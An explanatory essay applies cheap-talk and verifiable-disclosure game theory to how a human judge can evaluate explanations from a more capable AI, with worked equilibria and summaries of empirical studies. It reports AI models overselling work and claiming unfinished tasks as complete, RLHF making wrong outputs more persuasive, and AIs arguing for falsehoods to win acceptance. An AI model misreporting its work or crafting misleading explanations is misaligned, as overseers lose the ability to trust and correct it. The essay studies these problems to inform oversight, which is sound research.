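# Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure: what a judge can learn from a more capable AI's explanations

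## What does a judge need from an AI's explanation?

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that studies advice from a party with a stake in how the listener uses it. One party has private information and sends a message to another, who then makes a decision that matters to both. Economists have used the theory to study stock analysts who recommend shares and managers who report profits. It also applies to an AI that answers a question and explains its answer to a person who knows less about the subject.

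The AI is the sender, and the person reading its answer is the judge (economists usually say "receiver"). The state is the fact that the sender knows and the judge does not, which here is whether the answer is correct or wrong. The message is everything the AI supplies along with the answer, such as a chain of reasoning, a list of checks or a proof. The judge, who cannot redo the work, reads the message and then accepts or rejects the answer.

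In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A reader who cannot follow the mathematics can judge the other results by little more than how the text reads.

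### The judge's decision in numbers

Suppose the AI's answer is correct with probability 0.6, and the judge knows this, perhaps from the AI's results on similar earlier questions. Accepting a correct answer is worth 1 to the judge. Accepting a wrong one is worth −2, because acting on a mistake does more harm here than acting on a correct answer does good. Rejecting is worth 0 either way.

Write p for the judge's belief that the answer is correct. Accepting then brings an expected gain of p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2, which comes to 3p − 2. That is negative below p = 2/3 and positive above it, so the judge accepts only when belief reaches 2/3. (At exactly 2/3 the two choices tie, and the judge in this example accepts.)

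Without an explanation, the judge's belief that an answer is correct stays at 0.6. Accepting would earn −0.2 on average, so the judge rejects and earns 0, even though six in ten answers are correct. A judge who knew whether each answer was correct would accept the correct ones, reject the wrong ones, and earn 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average. The value of information is the difference between what a decision-maker expects to earn with it and without it, so perfect information is worth 0.6 to this judge. No explanation can be worth more than that, because a judge with perfect information already makes the best choice every time.

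Real explanations fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose that every correct answer comes with a convincing explanation, and so does a share q of the wrong answers. After reading a convincing explanation, the judge can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new information, to work out how likely the answer is to be correct. This is the probability that an answer is both correct and convincingly explained, divided by the probability that it is convincingly explained, or 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4q). A judge who accepts answers based on whether their explanations are convincing earns 0.6 − 0.8q on average.

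| Share of wrong answers with a convincing explanation (q) | Belief after reading one | Decision | Judge's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | accept | 0.6 |
| 1/4 | 0.86 | accept | 0.4 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | accept | 0.2 |
| 3/4 | 0.67 | accept (a tie) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | reject | 0 |

The judge needs convincing explanations to be rarer for wrong answers than for correct ones, and rare enough that seeing one raises the judge's belief that the answer is correct above 2/3. How good an explanation seems on its own doesn't matter. If q were 0.8, a convincing explanation would raise that belief from 0.60 to only about 0.65. The judge would still reject the answer, so the explanation would be worth nothing even though it was informative.

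The ceiling of 0.6 depends on the AI's accuracy. If 90% of its answers were correct, the judge would accept them without an explanation and earn 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Perfect information would raise that to 0.9, so the best possible explanation would be worth only 0.2. In general, the ceiling equals the AI's accuracy when accuracy is below 2/3, and twice its error rate above that. It is highest at 2/3, where accepting and rejecting have the same expected payoff.

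Information can never hurt this judge, because the judge is free to ignore it and nobody else reacts to what the judge learns. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example, in the spirit of a point the economist Thomas Schelling made in 1960, where someone else does react. A well-informed AI can publicly prove that a defender is strong, so an attacker who sees no proof concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. On average, the defender does worse than if the AI had not been there. A lone judge deciding whether to accept an answer faces no such attacker, but a company might if its rivals read the same explanations.

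### Why the AI may want something else

The judge wants to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. Suppose the AI gains 1 if the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. Their interests then align when the answer is correct and conflict when it is wrong, but the judge cannot tell which case they are in.

Developers train many language models with roughly this payoff. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. A rater who cannot tell whether an answer is correct will reward one that looks correct. Commercial pressure can have the same effect if customers pay for answers that satisfy them and find the errors much later or never.

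Redwood Research's blog post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI outputs that oversold the work, played down problems and claimed completion when parts of the task were missing. The post is based mostly on one researcher's work with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, two earlier models from the AI company Anthropic. These problems were worst on large tasks that a program could not easily check. The researcher suspects the main cause is how developers grade such tasks during training. Reviews by a second copy of the model helped, though some write-ups convinced the reviewer that the first copy had done things it had not.

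This is one person's experience, on tasks harder than most users set. The researcher had not seen Anthropic's models tell a plain and obviously intentional lie, and a model that had skipped part of a task typically admitted it at once when asked whether it had followed the full instructions. The economic models can still apply, because they require only a sender whose messages tend toward whatever wins acceptance, and training on approval could produce that without any intention behind it. But they also assume that the sender knows the state, which fits this experience less well. When an AI model gave a bad excuse for stopping early, the researcher often could not tell whether it "believed" the excuse, and a sender that has misled itself has less to reveal than the theory assumes.

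A judge may also not know whether the AI is aligned. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a designer who takes advice from an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. The misaligned type recommends each course of action as often as the aligned type would, so the designer can learn nothing about the AI's type from how often it makes each recommendation.

### Talk and evidence

A man selling a used car tells the buyer that it has never let him down. He loses nothing by saying this, it commits him to nothing, and the buyer cannot check it, so he could say the same about an unreliable car. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

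Now suppose he hands over a passing inspection report, which the buyer can confirm with the garage. The owner of a car that failed its inspection can keep quiet about the failure, but he cannot produce a passing report. A message that a sender can send only in some states is evidence, because receiving it rules out the other states. When the sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, the communication is called verifiable disclosure. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a graduate course at MIT, gives the formal distinction, which is that the set of messages available to the sender depends on the state when information is verifiable but not in cheap talk.

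An AI's explanation usually contains both cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. "I have double-checked every step" is cheap talk, since a model can write it whether the argument is sound or not. A proof that passes Lean's checker is evidence for the statement it formalizes because, barring bugs in the checker, a false statement has no such proof. But the proof doesn't support every claim in the accompanying text. As Techno-Science notes, a formal proof does not show that a result is new or important.

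How the judge should interpret either kind of message depends on how the sender chooses it. The table above took q as given, but an AI that gains from acceptance would want to choose q itself, and a sensible judge would expect it to. The sender's best choice therefore depends on how the judge will respond, and the judge's best response depends on how the sender chooses. Game theorists handle this circularity with the concept of equilibrium. The sender's strategy specifies which message to send in each state, and the judge's strategy specifies what to do after each message. In Wolitzky's definition, a pair of strategies and a set of beliefs form an equilibrium if they meet three conditions. First, given the judge's strategy, the sender could not do better in any state by sending a different message. Second, given the judge's beliefs, the judge could not do better after any message by making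 a different decision. Third, the judge's beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule for every message the sender actually uses.

The last condition makes this judge hard to fool, because the judge knows the sender's habits and allows for them, even without knowing the state. If the AI writes a convincing explanation for every answer, right or wrong, the judge's belief stays at 0.6 after reading one. An equilibrium in which messages carry no information and the judge ignores them is called babbling, and with cheap talk one always exists. When the sender wants acceptance whatever the state, no equilibrium is more useful to the judge. Evidence can reverse this result through unraveling, in which the judge comes to assume the worst when the sender discloses nothing.

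### Two literatures and a proposal about AI

Both families of models date from the early 1980s. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) traces verifiable disclosure to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. It traces cheap talk to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, and to work by Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey that circulated in 1981. Schelling had already noticed that talk works differently when interests coincide than when they conflict. According to Wolitzky, Crawford and Sobel set out to understand cases where interests partly coincide.

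Kartik treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the ends of a scale. In cheap talk, lying carries no penalty, and in verifiable disclosure it is impossible. Most real senders fall in between. They can lie, but an audit may catch them, falsifying records takes effort, or they dislike lying. Much of the argument about AI explanations is about where they belong on this scale. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) places unstructured conversation with an AI near the cheap-talk end, because the AI's outputs can seem competent without being accurate, so the human has to check them. It ranks verifiable disclosure as more trustworthy than cheap talk, and Bayesian persuasion as more trustworthy still. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender fixes its reporting rule in advance and the judge knows the rule. Ranking it above verifiable disclosure is doubtful, because a sender that picks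 its own rule could pick the one in the table's fourth row, where three in four wrong answers get a convincing explanation and the judge gains nothing.

*Human arguments and AI control*, a blog post by Paul Christiano on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), considers defining an action as good to the extent that a person would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its merits, its drawbacks and the alternatives. Another definition relies on what the person would conclude after a long and idealized process of reflection. Christiano thought this second definition was conceptually useful but much harder to act on, since nobody can carry out the reflection, whereas developers can train an AI to explain.

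The drawback of the practical definition is that the person has to tell good actions from bad using explanations that come from systems trained to be compelling and that nobody selected for honesty. Christiano proposed studying the problem with human experts first. In his setup, the experts care neither about the user nor about what is true, and the subject is complex. The user has little time and wants to decide nearly as well as the experts would if they cared, but can influence them only by controlling what they are rewarded for. He thought the comparison was limited because human experts may follow the norms of civil discussion even when breaking them would earn more reward, and they may be bad at deception.

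Christiano wrote that he did not really know of a literature on this question. The economics of strategic communication covers a good part of it by studying what a self-interested expert's words can convey when the listener knows the expert's incentives. It covers less of how an explanation teaches the listener new concepts, because the listeners in its models already understand every message they receive. Its basic models also do not let the listener set the expert's rewards, which Christiano took to be the listener's one real power.

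The short preprint *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models the alignment version as a game. An AI knows the right answer to a question and a human does not. The AI earns a point if the human chooses the answer it proposed, and it gains or loses a smaller amount if the human's choice is correct. The human neglects selection, meaning that they find an answer more likely after each argument for it and don't account for the AI having chosen which argument to present. True answers may be somewhat easier to argue for than false ones.

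Even a well-meaning AI can end up lying in this game. Suppose the human initially gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the unlikely one is true, and an argument for it multiplies its odds by about 4.5. If the AI argues for the true answer, the human's probability for it rises from 0.1 to about 0.33, and the human still picks the other answer. The human will be wrong whichever answer the AI proposes, so concern for the human gives the AI no reason to be honest, and it can win the point by proposing the answer the human already favors. This happens partly because the judge takes arguments at face value, which the judge in classical cheap-talk models never does.

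## Can an explanation that cannot be checked show that an answer is correct?

Unlike the human in Sornwanee's model, the judge in the running example takes the AI's habits into account. This prevents bad decisions, but it doesn't make the explanations useful. If the AI gets a payoff of 1 from every acceptance and the judge can't check anything, the judge's payoff is 0 in every equilibrium, the same as with no explanation.

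### The proof

Let r(m) be the probability that the judge accepts the answer after reading message m. The AI gains 1 if the judge accepts and 0 otherwise, so sending m earns it r(m) on average, whether its answer is correct or wrong. In both cases, it therefore sends a message with the highest probability of acceptance, r*. It may use several messages, but only if each has this same probability.

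The judge therefore accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, r*. In the running example, the judge's expected gain is 0.6r* − 0.8r* = −0.2r*. Rejecting every answer would give the judge 0, so in equilibrium r* must be 0, and the judge rejects even the six in ten answers that are correct. The AI also loses, since it would earn 0.6 on average if the judge could tell which answers were correct.

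The table in the previous section shows how a judge can come to stop trusting explanations. Suppose that only a quarter of wrong answers come with a convincing explanation, and the judge accepts any answer that has one. The judge gains 0.4 on average. But the AI could gain 1 on each wrong answer the judge rejects by writing a convincing explanation for it too. Once more than three-quarters of its wrong answers have one, the judge does better to stop accepting answers.

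The judge's beliefs can still shift slightly in equilibrium. In the earlier case where q was 0.8, the judge rejects every answer whatever the explanation, so the AI has no reason to change how it explains its answers. The proof shows that explanations cannot improve the judge's decisions, but they may still contain some information.

The result also does not depend on the AI being right only 60% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, the judge would expect 0.7r* but could get 0.7 by accepting every answer, so r* would have to be 1. The judge would then accept every answer, and the explanation would again add nothing.

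*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives a more general version. If the sender ranks the receiver's possible decisions the same way in every state, then, leaving ties aside, the receiver takes the same action in every state in equilibrium. The paper's example is a job market in which applicants can make any claim without effort or penalty. Every applicant makes whichever claim leads to the highest wage, so employers pay them all the same.

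### Why length and detail do not help

The proof holds whatever a message contains. The model in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) allows a message to be any natural-language text up to a certain length, so it could be "trust me" or a forty-page explanation with numbered steps and caveats. If the long explanation got more answers accepted, the AI would write one for wrong answers too.

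The length of an explanation can be informative when a person writes it, because writing takes effort. Economists call this costly signaling. In the standard example, which Sobel takes from the economist Michael Spence, able workers get more education to show employers their ability, which works only if education is easier for them than for others. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* argues that an AI's costly signals lose value because the AI can also appear competent with little effort.

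Even an explanation that lowered the AI's payoff would not help the judge if the reduction were the same for correct and wrong answers. Suppose a long explanation lowers the payoff by c, which is less than 1, and a short one doesn't lower it. For the judge to gain anything, some message must raise the judge's belief that the answer is correct above 2/3, so that the judge accepts for certain. The AI earns at least 1 − c from that message. But the judge's beliefs must average 0.6, so some other message must leave belief below 2/3. The judge rejects after that message, so the AI would do better to switch to the one the judge accepts. Only a reduction that is larger for wrong answers, or large enough to cancel the whole gain from acceptance, could prevent this switch.

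### The imitation assumption

The proof assumes that an AI with a wrong answer can send any message that an AI with a correct answer can send. This imitation assumption follows from Wolitzky's definition of cheap talk.

In practice, the two explanations only have to look the same to the judge. A specialist might find the false step on page 12 of a proof, but a judge who would never find it can't tell the flawed proof from a sound one. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on the gap between the AI's skill at writing and the judge's skill at reading.

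The assumption generally becomes more plausible as the AI becomes more capable and the judge does not. A stronger model can hide a weak step better, anticipate the judge's doubts, or write many drafts and choose the most convincing. An AI that sincerely believes a wrong answer will also explain it as confidently as a correct one, so the judge learns no more than if the AI were lying.

Greater capability could also help the judge. A stronger AI may find a demonstration of a true claim that is simple enough for the judge to follow, when no such demonstration may exist for a false claim. A wrong answer can also be hard to defend in a long conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for assigned right or wrong answers and found that the models struggled to defend some of the wrong ones coherently.

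Overall, though, Jones and colleagues found little advantage in arguing for the truth. Their participants answered two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, discussed some of them with a model for up to five minutes, and then answered again. Models defending the truth did better only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. When participants saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation, true hints did no better than false ones. The choice of questions may have made it easier to argue for falsehoods. An earlier group of students had answered only 47% of the questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that the wrong answer was often the intuitive one.

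In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used harder questions, from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Each participant saw eight answers from an AI, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Some saw only the answers. Others also saw an argument for each answer, right or wrong, which a language model had written after the fact.

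The arguments raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 75%. Based on the paper's accuracy figures, they also raised acceptance of wrong answers, from about 53% to 58%. Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative", which is a little too strong, because the arguments raised acceptance of correct answers more than wrong ones. Still, they didn't help much. If the judge in the running example relied on the verdict of a typical participant who had read the argument, a favorable verdict would raise the judge's belief from 0.60 to 0.66, just short of the 2/3 needed to accept.

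Other participants saw the AI's raw reasoning, the text it generated while working out the answer. For this group, the same calculation gives a belief slightly above 2/3 and an average gain to the judge of about 0.01 out of a possible 0.6. With only 25 participants in each group, neither group's result is clearly different from the threshold. Imitation was imperfect in this experiment, but close enough that the explanations would have helped this judge very little.

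AI judges may be no better protected. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) studies models that judge answers about images. It finds that an explanation that reads plausibly is enough to mislead them, whether or not its claims match the image.

### When accepted errors cost the AI something

So far the AI has lost nothing when the judge accepted a wrong answer. Suppose it now loses k when that happens. The loss could be a fine, a penalty in training, damage to its developer's reputation, or the AI's own concern for the judge. The AI still gets 1 when the judge accepts a correct answer and 0 when the judge rejects an answer, but it gets 1 − k when the judge accepts a wrong one.

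Suppose an AI says whether its answer is correct, and the judge believes it. The AI has no reason to lie when its answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, the AI gets 0 by admitting the error and 1 − k by hiding it, so it is willing to admit the error if k is at least 1. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and the judge earns the full 0.6.

If k is below 1, the AI still prefers acceptance when its answer is wrong. At k = 0.9 it gains only 0.1 from each wrong answer the judge accepts, but it will still choose the message with the best chance of acceptance. The earlier proof therefore applies, and the judge earns 0, just as at k = 0. Honest reporting becomes possible only when k reaches 1. At exactly 1, the AI neither gains nor loses when the judge accepts a wrong answer, so someone setting the penalty would want it somewhat higher. The change is abrupt because the judge has only two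 choices. When the judge can choose from a range of decisions, the AI's messages can convey rough information even if their interests partly conflict.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows the same contrast with a worker called Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. Her employer thinks the two equally likely and wants to give her a demanding job only if her ability is high. In one version, a low-ability Sally gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one, so she tells the truth. In another, the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor her work, so she gets 2 from it even if her ability is low. She then claims high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer ignores the claim and, given the employer's payoffs, always gives her the undemanding job, even when her ability is high.

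Kamada and Siththaranjan (2024) prove in the working paper *When Can Communication Be Informative?* that when a receiver has two choices, messages can affect the decision only if both sides prefer acceptance in at least one state and rejection in at least one other. If the two sides agree in every state, an equilibrium with useful communication always exists. If they agree in some states and disagree in others, whether one exists depends on each state's probability and stakes.

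An AI could easily face such a mixture of states, because some errors come to light and others never do. Suppose the AI knows which of its errors will come to light, and loses 2 if the judge accepts one of those but loses nothing if the judge accepts any other error. It will admit the errors that would come to light and claim that all its other answers are correct. In the earlier table, q was the share of wrong answers with a convincing explanation; here it is the share of errors that stay hidden. If half of the errors stay hidden, the judge gains 0.2 on average. If more than three-quarters do, even the answers the AI vouches for are too risky to accept, so its admissions don't help the judge.

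If the AI cannot tell which errors will be discovered, only the average penalty matters. When one accepted error in ten is discovered later, the penalty for each discovery has to be at least 10 for k to reach 1. The less often a judge discovers errors, the more severe the penalty has to be to get honest reports.

### Why babbling is always possible

Communication can fail even when the AI has an incentive to be honest. Suppose k is 5, so the AI wants the judge to reject every wrong answer. If the judge ignores all explanations and rejects everything, the AI gets 0 whatever it writes, so it loses nothing by writing the same explanation every time. The judge is then right to ignore what it writes. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, so this is an equilibrium. Sobel points out that communication can fail in this way even when the two sides want exactly the same thing.

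The AI can't necessarily change the judge's response by trying a new kind of message. Babichenko and colleagues explain that the receiver can interpret a message the sender never normally uses as if it were one of the usual ones. A judge who does this would respond to an unusually frank explanation the same way as to any other.

Farrell and Rabin accept this logic but think the result is absurd when interests agree. People who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Sally would hate the undemanding job if her ability is high and the demanding job if it is low, so she has reason to say that her ability is high only when it is. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signaling, because the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

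In the running example, "this answer is correct" is self-signaling when k is above 1, so a judge who knows the AI's incentives and ignores the statement wastes useful information. When k is below 1, the AI wants the judge to believe the statement even when it is false, so ignoring it makes sense.

### Why real explanations still inform people

People do learn from explanations, including those from AI, which may seem to contradict the proof. But some of the apparent learning may be only persuasion. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when a correct answer cited no sources, adding an explanation raised participants' agreement with it from 67.2% to 78.2%. Explanations also made participants more likely to rely on incorrect answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that explanations increased people's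 reliance on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average.

Other explanations are informative because at least one of the proof's assumptions is false for them. Often the speaker and the listener share interests. A colleague who will have to fix the problems a wrong answer causes and a doctor who wants the patient to recover both have a high k.

The AI's and the judge's interests can overlap even when the AI cares only about acceptance. Suppose the AI has two candidate answers, exactly one of them correct, and the judge thinks each is equally likely to be right. Without help, the judge rejects both. If the AI gains 1 whichever answer the judge accepts, it loses nothing by naming the correct one, and a judge who trusts it gains 1. Wolitzky describes a similar case, in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. By saying which good is better,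 the seller raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

This honesty is fragile, because the AI gains nothing by telling the truth instead of lying. Wolitzky notes that such equilibria may not survive small changes in the sender's preferences. If the AI found one answer slightly easier to defend, it would always name that one, and the judge would learn nothing. The two-answer case also assumes that one of the two answers is correct. An AI that had found no correct answer would still gain by recommending something.

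Many explanations also contain something the listener can check. Someone who doubts that 91 is composite can multiply 7 by 13, and nobody can show the same of 97, which is prime. Because a false claim can't be backed by an imitation of this explanation, the proof no longer applies. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) proposes building on this by having AI agents give structured reasoning that other agents can verify to a limited extent.

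Finally, many senders do not choose their words strategically. Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less, and question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) reviews laboratory experiments in which participants often revealed more than even the most informative equilibrium predicts. A language model might be similarly candid if it learned to explain things from people who were mostly trying to be understood. A judge could then learn from the model's explanations even though the model would gain by misleading the judge.

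Training on human approval can make a model less candid. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. On programming tasks, human evaluators' error rate in judging the output rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The training made wrong programs more convincing without making the models better at the task.

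## How much gets through when interests diverge only partly?

In the last section, the judge could only accept or reject an answer, and the AI's statements mostly helped either a great deal or not at all. But many decisions are a matter of degree. A judge might spend five minutes checking an answer that seems 90% likely to be right, and an hour checking one that seems 40% likely. This judge needs the AI to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and the AI's interests may favor an estimate that is somewhat too high, but not as high as possible.

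Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows that a sender whose interests partly diverge from the judge's can convey rough figures but not exact ones. In what economists call a partition equilibrium, the sender's message reveals only which of several intervals the state lies in. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the judge can learn.

### The model

Let the state s be the probability that the AI's answer is right. The AI knows s, but the judge knows only that s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After reading the AI's message, the judge chooses an estimate a of s and loses (a − s)², so large errors count disproportionately. The AI loses (a − s − b)², so it does best when the judge overestimates s by b, the AI's bias.

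This kind of bias could arise in training. Suppose a developer penalizes an AI for the judge's squared error but also rewards it for being trusted, at a rate of 0.24 for each unit by which the judge's estimate rises. Multiplying out the squares shows that this AI behaves exactly like one with b = 0.12. It wants the judge's estimate to be 0.12 above the truth, because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward.

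Exact reporting fails for any positive b. If the judge believed every figure, an AI with a 50% chance of being right would say 62%. A judge who knew this would subtract 12 points, so the AI would add 24, and so on, with no figure at which both sides would stop.

### Deriving the intervals

Suppose instead that the AI reports only an interval. The judge's best estimate is the interval's midpoint, since the state is equally likely to be anywhere inside it. For two neighboring intervals, from x to y and from y to z, the judge's estimates are (x + y)/2 and (y + z)/2.

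An AI whose state is exactly y must be indifferent between the two reports. If it preferred the higher one, so would an AI with a state slightly below y, and the boundary would not hold. Because losses depend only on distance, indifference means that the AI's favorite estimate, y + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

y + b = (x + 2y + z)/4

Rearranging gives z − y = (y − x) + 4b, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. With N intervals, the first of length L, the lengths are L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on. They must add up to 1, so L = 1/N − 2b(N − 1). Since L must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. *Truthful AI Advisors*, which measures language models against these partitions, gives the largest possible N as −1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

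At b = 0.12 the formula gives 1.6, so at most two intervals are possible. The first has length 1/2 − 0.24 = 0.26. The AI can say "low", meaning that its chance of being right is between 0 and 0.26, or "high", meaning between 0.26 and 1. The judge responds with estimates of 0.13 and 0.63. An AI on the boundary would like an estimate of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both of the judge's estimates.

The judge's expected loss comes from the uncertainty that remains after the message. Within an interval of length L, the average squared error is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L, so each interval contributes L³/12. With no information, the only interval runs from 0 to 1, and the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With the two intervals above, the loss is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035, so a message with only two possible values removes more than half of the judge's loss.

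At b = 0.04 there can be four intervals, with lengths of 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, and the loss falls to about 0.013.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Boundaries between them | Judge's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

As b approaches 1/4, the lower of the two intervals shrinks toward zero. Just before communication ends, the AI can credibly convey only that an answer is almost certainly wrong. At b = 1/4 it can't convey even that, although it would still prefer an estimate of 0.25 to one of 0.5 when its answer has no chance of being right.

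The AI's bias also hurts the AI itself. Wolitzky shows that its expected loss is always the judge's loss plus b², so at b = 0.12 it loses about 0.050. If it could commit to reporting s exactly, and the judge knew this, it would lose only 0.014. The AI would therefore prefer a general policy of honesty, but it can't keep to one because in each particular case it would prefer to misreport s slightly.

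A finer vocabulary wouldn't help. Between any two estimates that the judge might make in equilibrium, the AI is indifferent at some state. Its favorite estimate at that state is b above the state and halfway between the two. The lower estimate can't be above that state, because the AI chooses it only when the state is lower. The two estimates must therefore be at least 2b apart. Only a limited number of estimates fit between 0 and 1 with that spacing, so the judge can't use all the precision in a phrase like "87.3% likely".

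### Why confident reports are the vaguest

In every row of the table with more than one interval, the top interval is the widest. At b = 0.04, the judge learns from the lowest report that the chance of being right is under 1%, but from the highest report only that it is above 51%.

Suppose the AI wants the judge's estimate to exceed the true state by b = 0.12, and the two sides begin with an even split, so that "high" means above 0.5. The judge's estimates would be 0.25 for "low" and 0.75 for "high". An AI with a state of 0.45 would want an estimate of 0.57, which is closer to 0.75, so it would say "high", as would every AI with a state above 0.38. Once the judge allowed for this, "high" would mean above 0.38, and the judge would respond to it with an estimate of only 0.69. AIs with slightly lower states would prefer that estimate to the one for "low", so they would say "high" too. The boundary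 would move to 0.32, then 0.29, and eventually settle at 0.26. An AI with a state below 0.26 would rather admit to being "low" than be overrated by more than it wants.

Low reports stay precise because few senders want to imitate them. A judge who knows that an AI leans toward overstatement can take "this is probably wrong" nearly at face value, but should treat "this is probably right" as covering a wide range. In this model, a confident report may not be enough to act on. At b = 0.12, the highest estimate that the AI's report can produce is 0.63. A bystander who overheard the report and faced the accept-or-reject choice from the earlier sections would reject every answer, because 0.63 is below the threshold of 2/3.

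In some cases, an AI that knows less can tell the judge more. Suppose b is 0.12 and the AI knows only which quarter of the range contains its chance of being right. If it reports the correct quarter, the judge's estimate is 0.12 below the one the AI prefers. If it claims the next quarter up, the estimate is 0.13 too high. It therefore tells the truth, and the judge's loss is about 0.005, a seventh of the 0.035 that results when the AI is fully informed. Wolitzky uses a similar example to show that honesty can survive when the sender can't exaggerate slightly. An AI with finer knowledge can do so again, so a better-calibrated AI with the same bias isn't automatically a better adviser.

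### Which equilibrium to expect

The table gives the most information that can get through, but less can also get through. At b = 0.04 there are equilibria with one interval (babbling), two, three and four, and the judge's losses are 0.083, 0.022, 0.0135 and 0.0132. The fourth interval adds almost nothing because it only separates out answers with less than a 1% chance of being right.

Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to focus on the equilibrium with the most intervals, because both sides prefer it before the AI learns the state. Once the AI knows the state, it may prefer an equilibrium with fewer intervals. For example, at b = 0.12, an AI that knows its answer has a 30% chance of being right wants the judge to estimate 0.42. It would rather be ignored, which leaves the estimate at 0.50, than say "high" and raise it to 0.63.

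Chen, Kartik and Sobel gave this choice some formal support in 2008, according to Wolitzky. They asked whether an AI with the worst possible answer would want to reveal that fact if it could prove it. Suppose b is 0.04 and the equilibrium has three intervals. An AI with the worst answer, a state of 0, gets an estimate of about 0.087 and would like 0.04. Proving its state would bring the estimate to 0, which is slightly closer to 0.04, so this equilibrium fails the test. With four intervals the AI gets 0.005, which is closer to 0.04 than 0 is, so it gains nothing by proving its state. In the uniform case, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

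The reasoning is that a sender known to exaggerate should be believable when it admits weakness. That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption about how people interpret messages. Chen, Kartik and Sobel also derived the test from small amounts of real honesty and trust, or from a slight disincentive to lie, provided that higher messages go with higher states and higher estimates. It is unclear whether honesty or trust alone would be enough. It is safer to treat the largest number of intervals as an upper limit than as a prediction.

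*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) uses a counterexample to show that the original proof that partition equilibria exist contained incorrect statements. The theorem was right, and the paper supplies a correct proof. Wolitzky locates the error in the step which says that if an equilibrium with N intervals exists, so does one with N − 1. None of the figures above depend on that step, because in the uniform case, if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, it is also less than 1 for every smaller N.

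### Changing the rules of the conversation

The ceiling applies to a single message from the AI. A conversation can do better, as in a result by Krishna and Morgan that Wolitzky describes. At b = 0.1, in the best single-message equilibrium, the AI says only whether s is above 0.3. In the conversation, the AI first says whether s is above 0.2. If it is, a random draw that neither side controls gives the AI a 5/9 chance to say whether s is also above 0.4. Otherwise, the judge must act knowing only that s is between 0.2 and 1. This risk keeps an AI with a state below 0.2 from claiming a higher one. The judge's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, a gain that is hardly worth the added complexity.

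The judge would gain much more from giving up some control. Suppose b is 0.12 and the judge could promise to adopt whatever figure the AI named, up to a cap of 0.88. The AI would name s + 0.12 whenever the cap allowed it. The judge would be too optimistic nearly every time, yet the expected loss would be only about 0.012, a third of what it is when the judge interprets the AI's messages as well as possible. A steady exaggeration of 0.12 does less damage than the vague messages the AI sends when it expects the judge to correct for its bias. The promise is hard to keep, because a judge who hears "0.62" and knows the bias will want to use 0.50. An organization could perhaps keep it with a fixed rule that ties the amount of checking to the AI's stated confidence.

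### Why a judge can believe a ranking

So far, the AI has wanted to push a single quantity upward. As b grows, it becomes more like the AI in the last section, which wanted acceptance whatever the state and could convey nothing useful about a single answer. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that such a sender can still say something credible if it knows about more than one thing.

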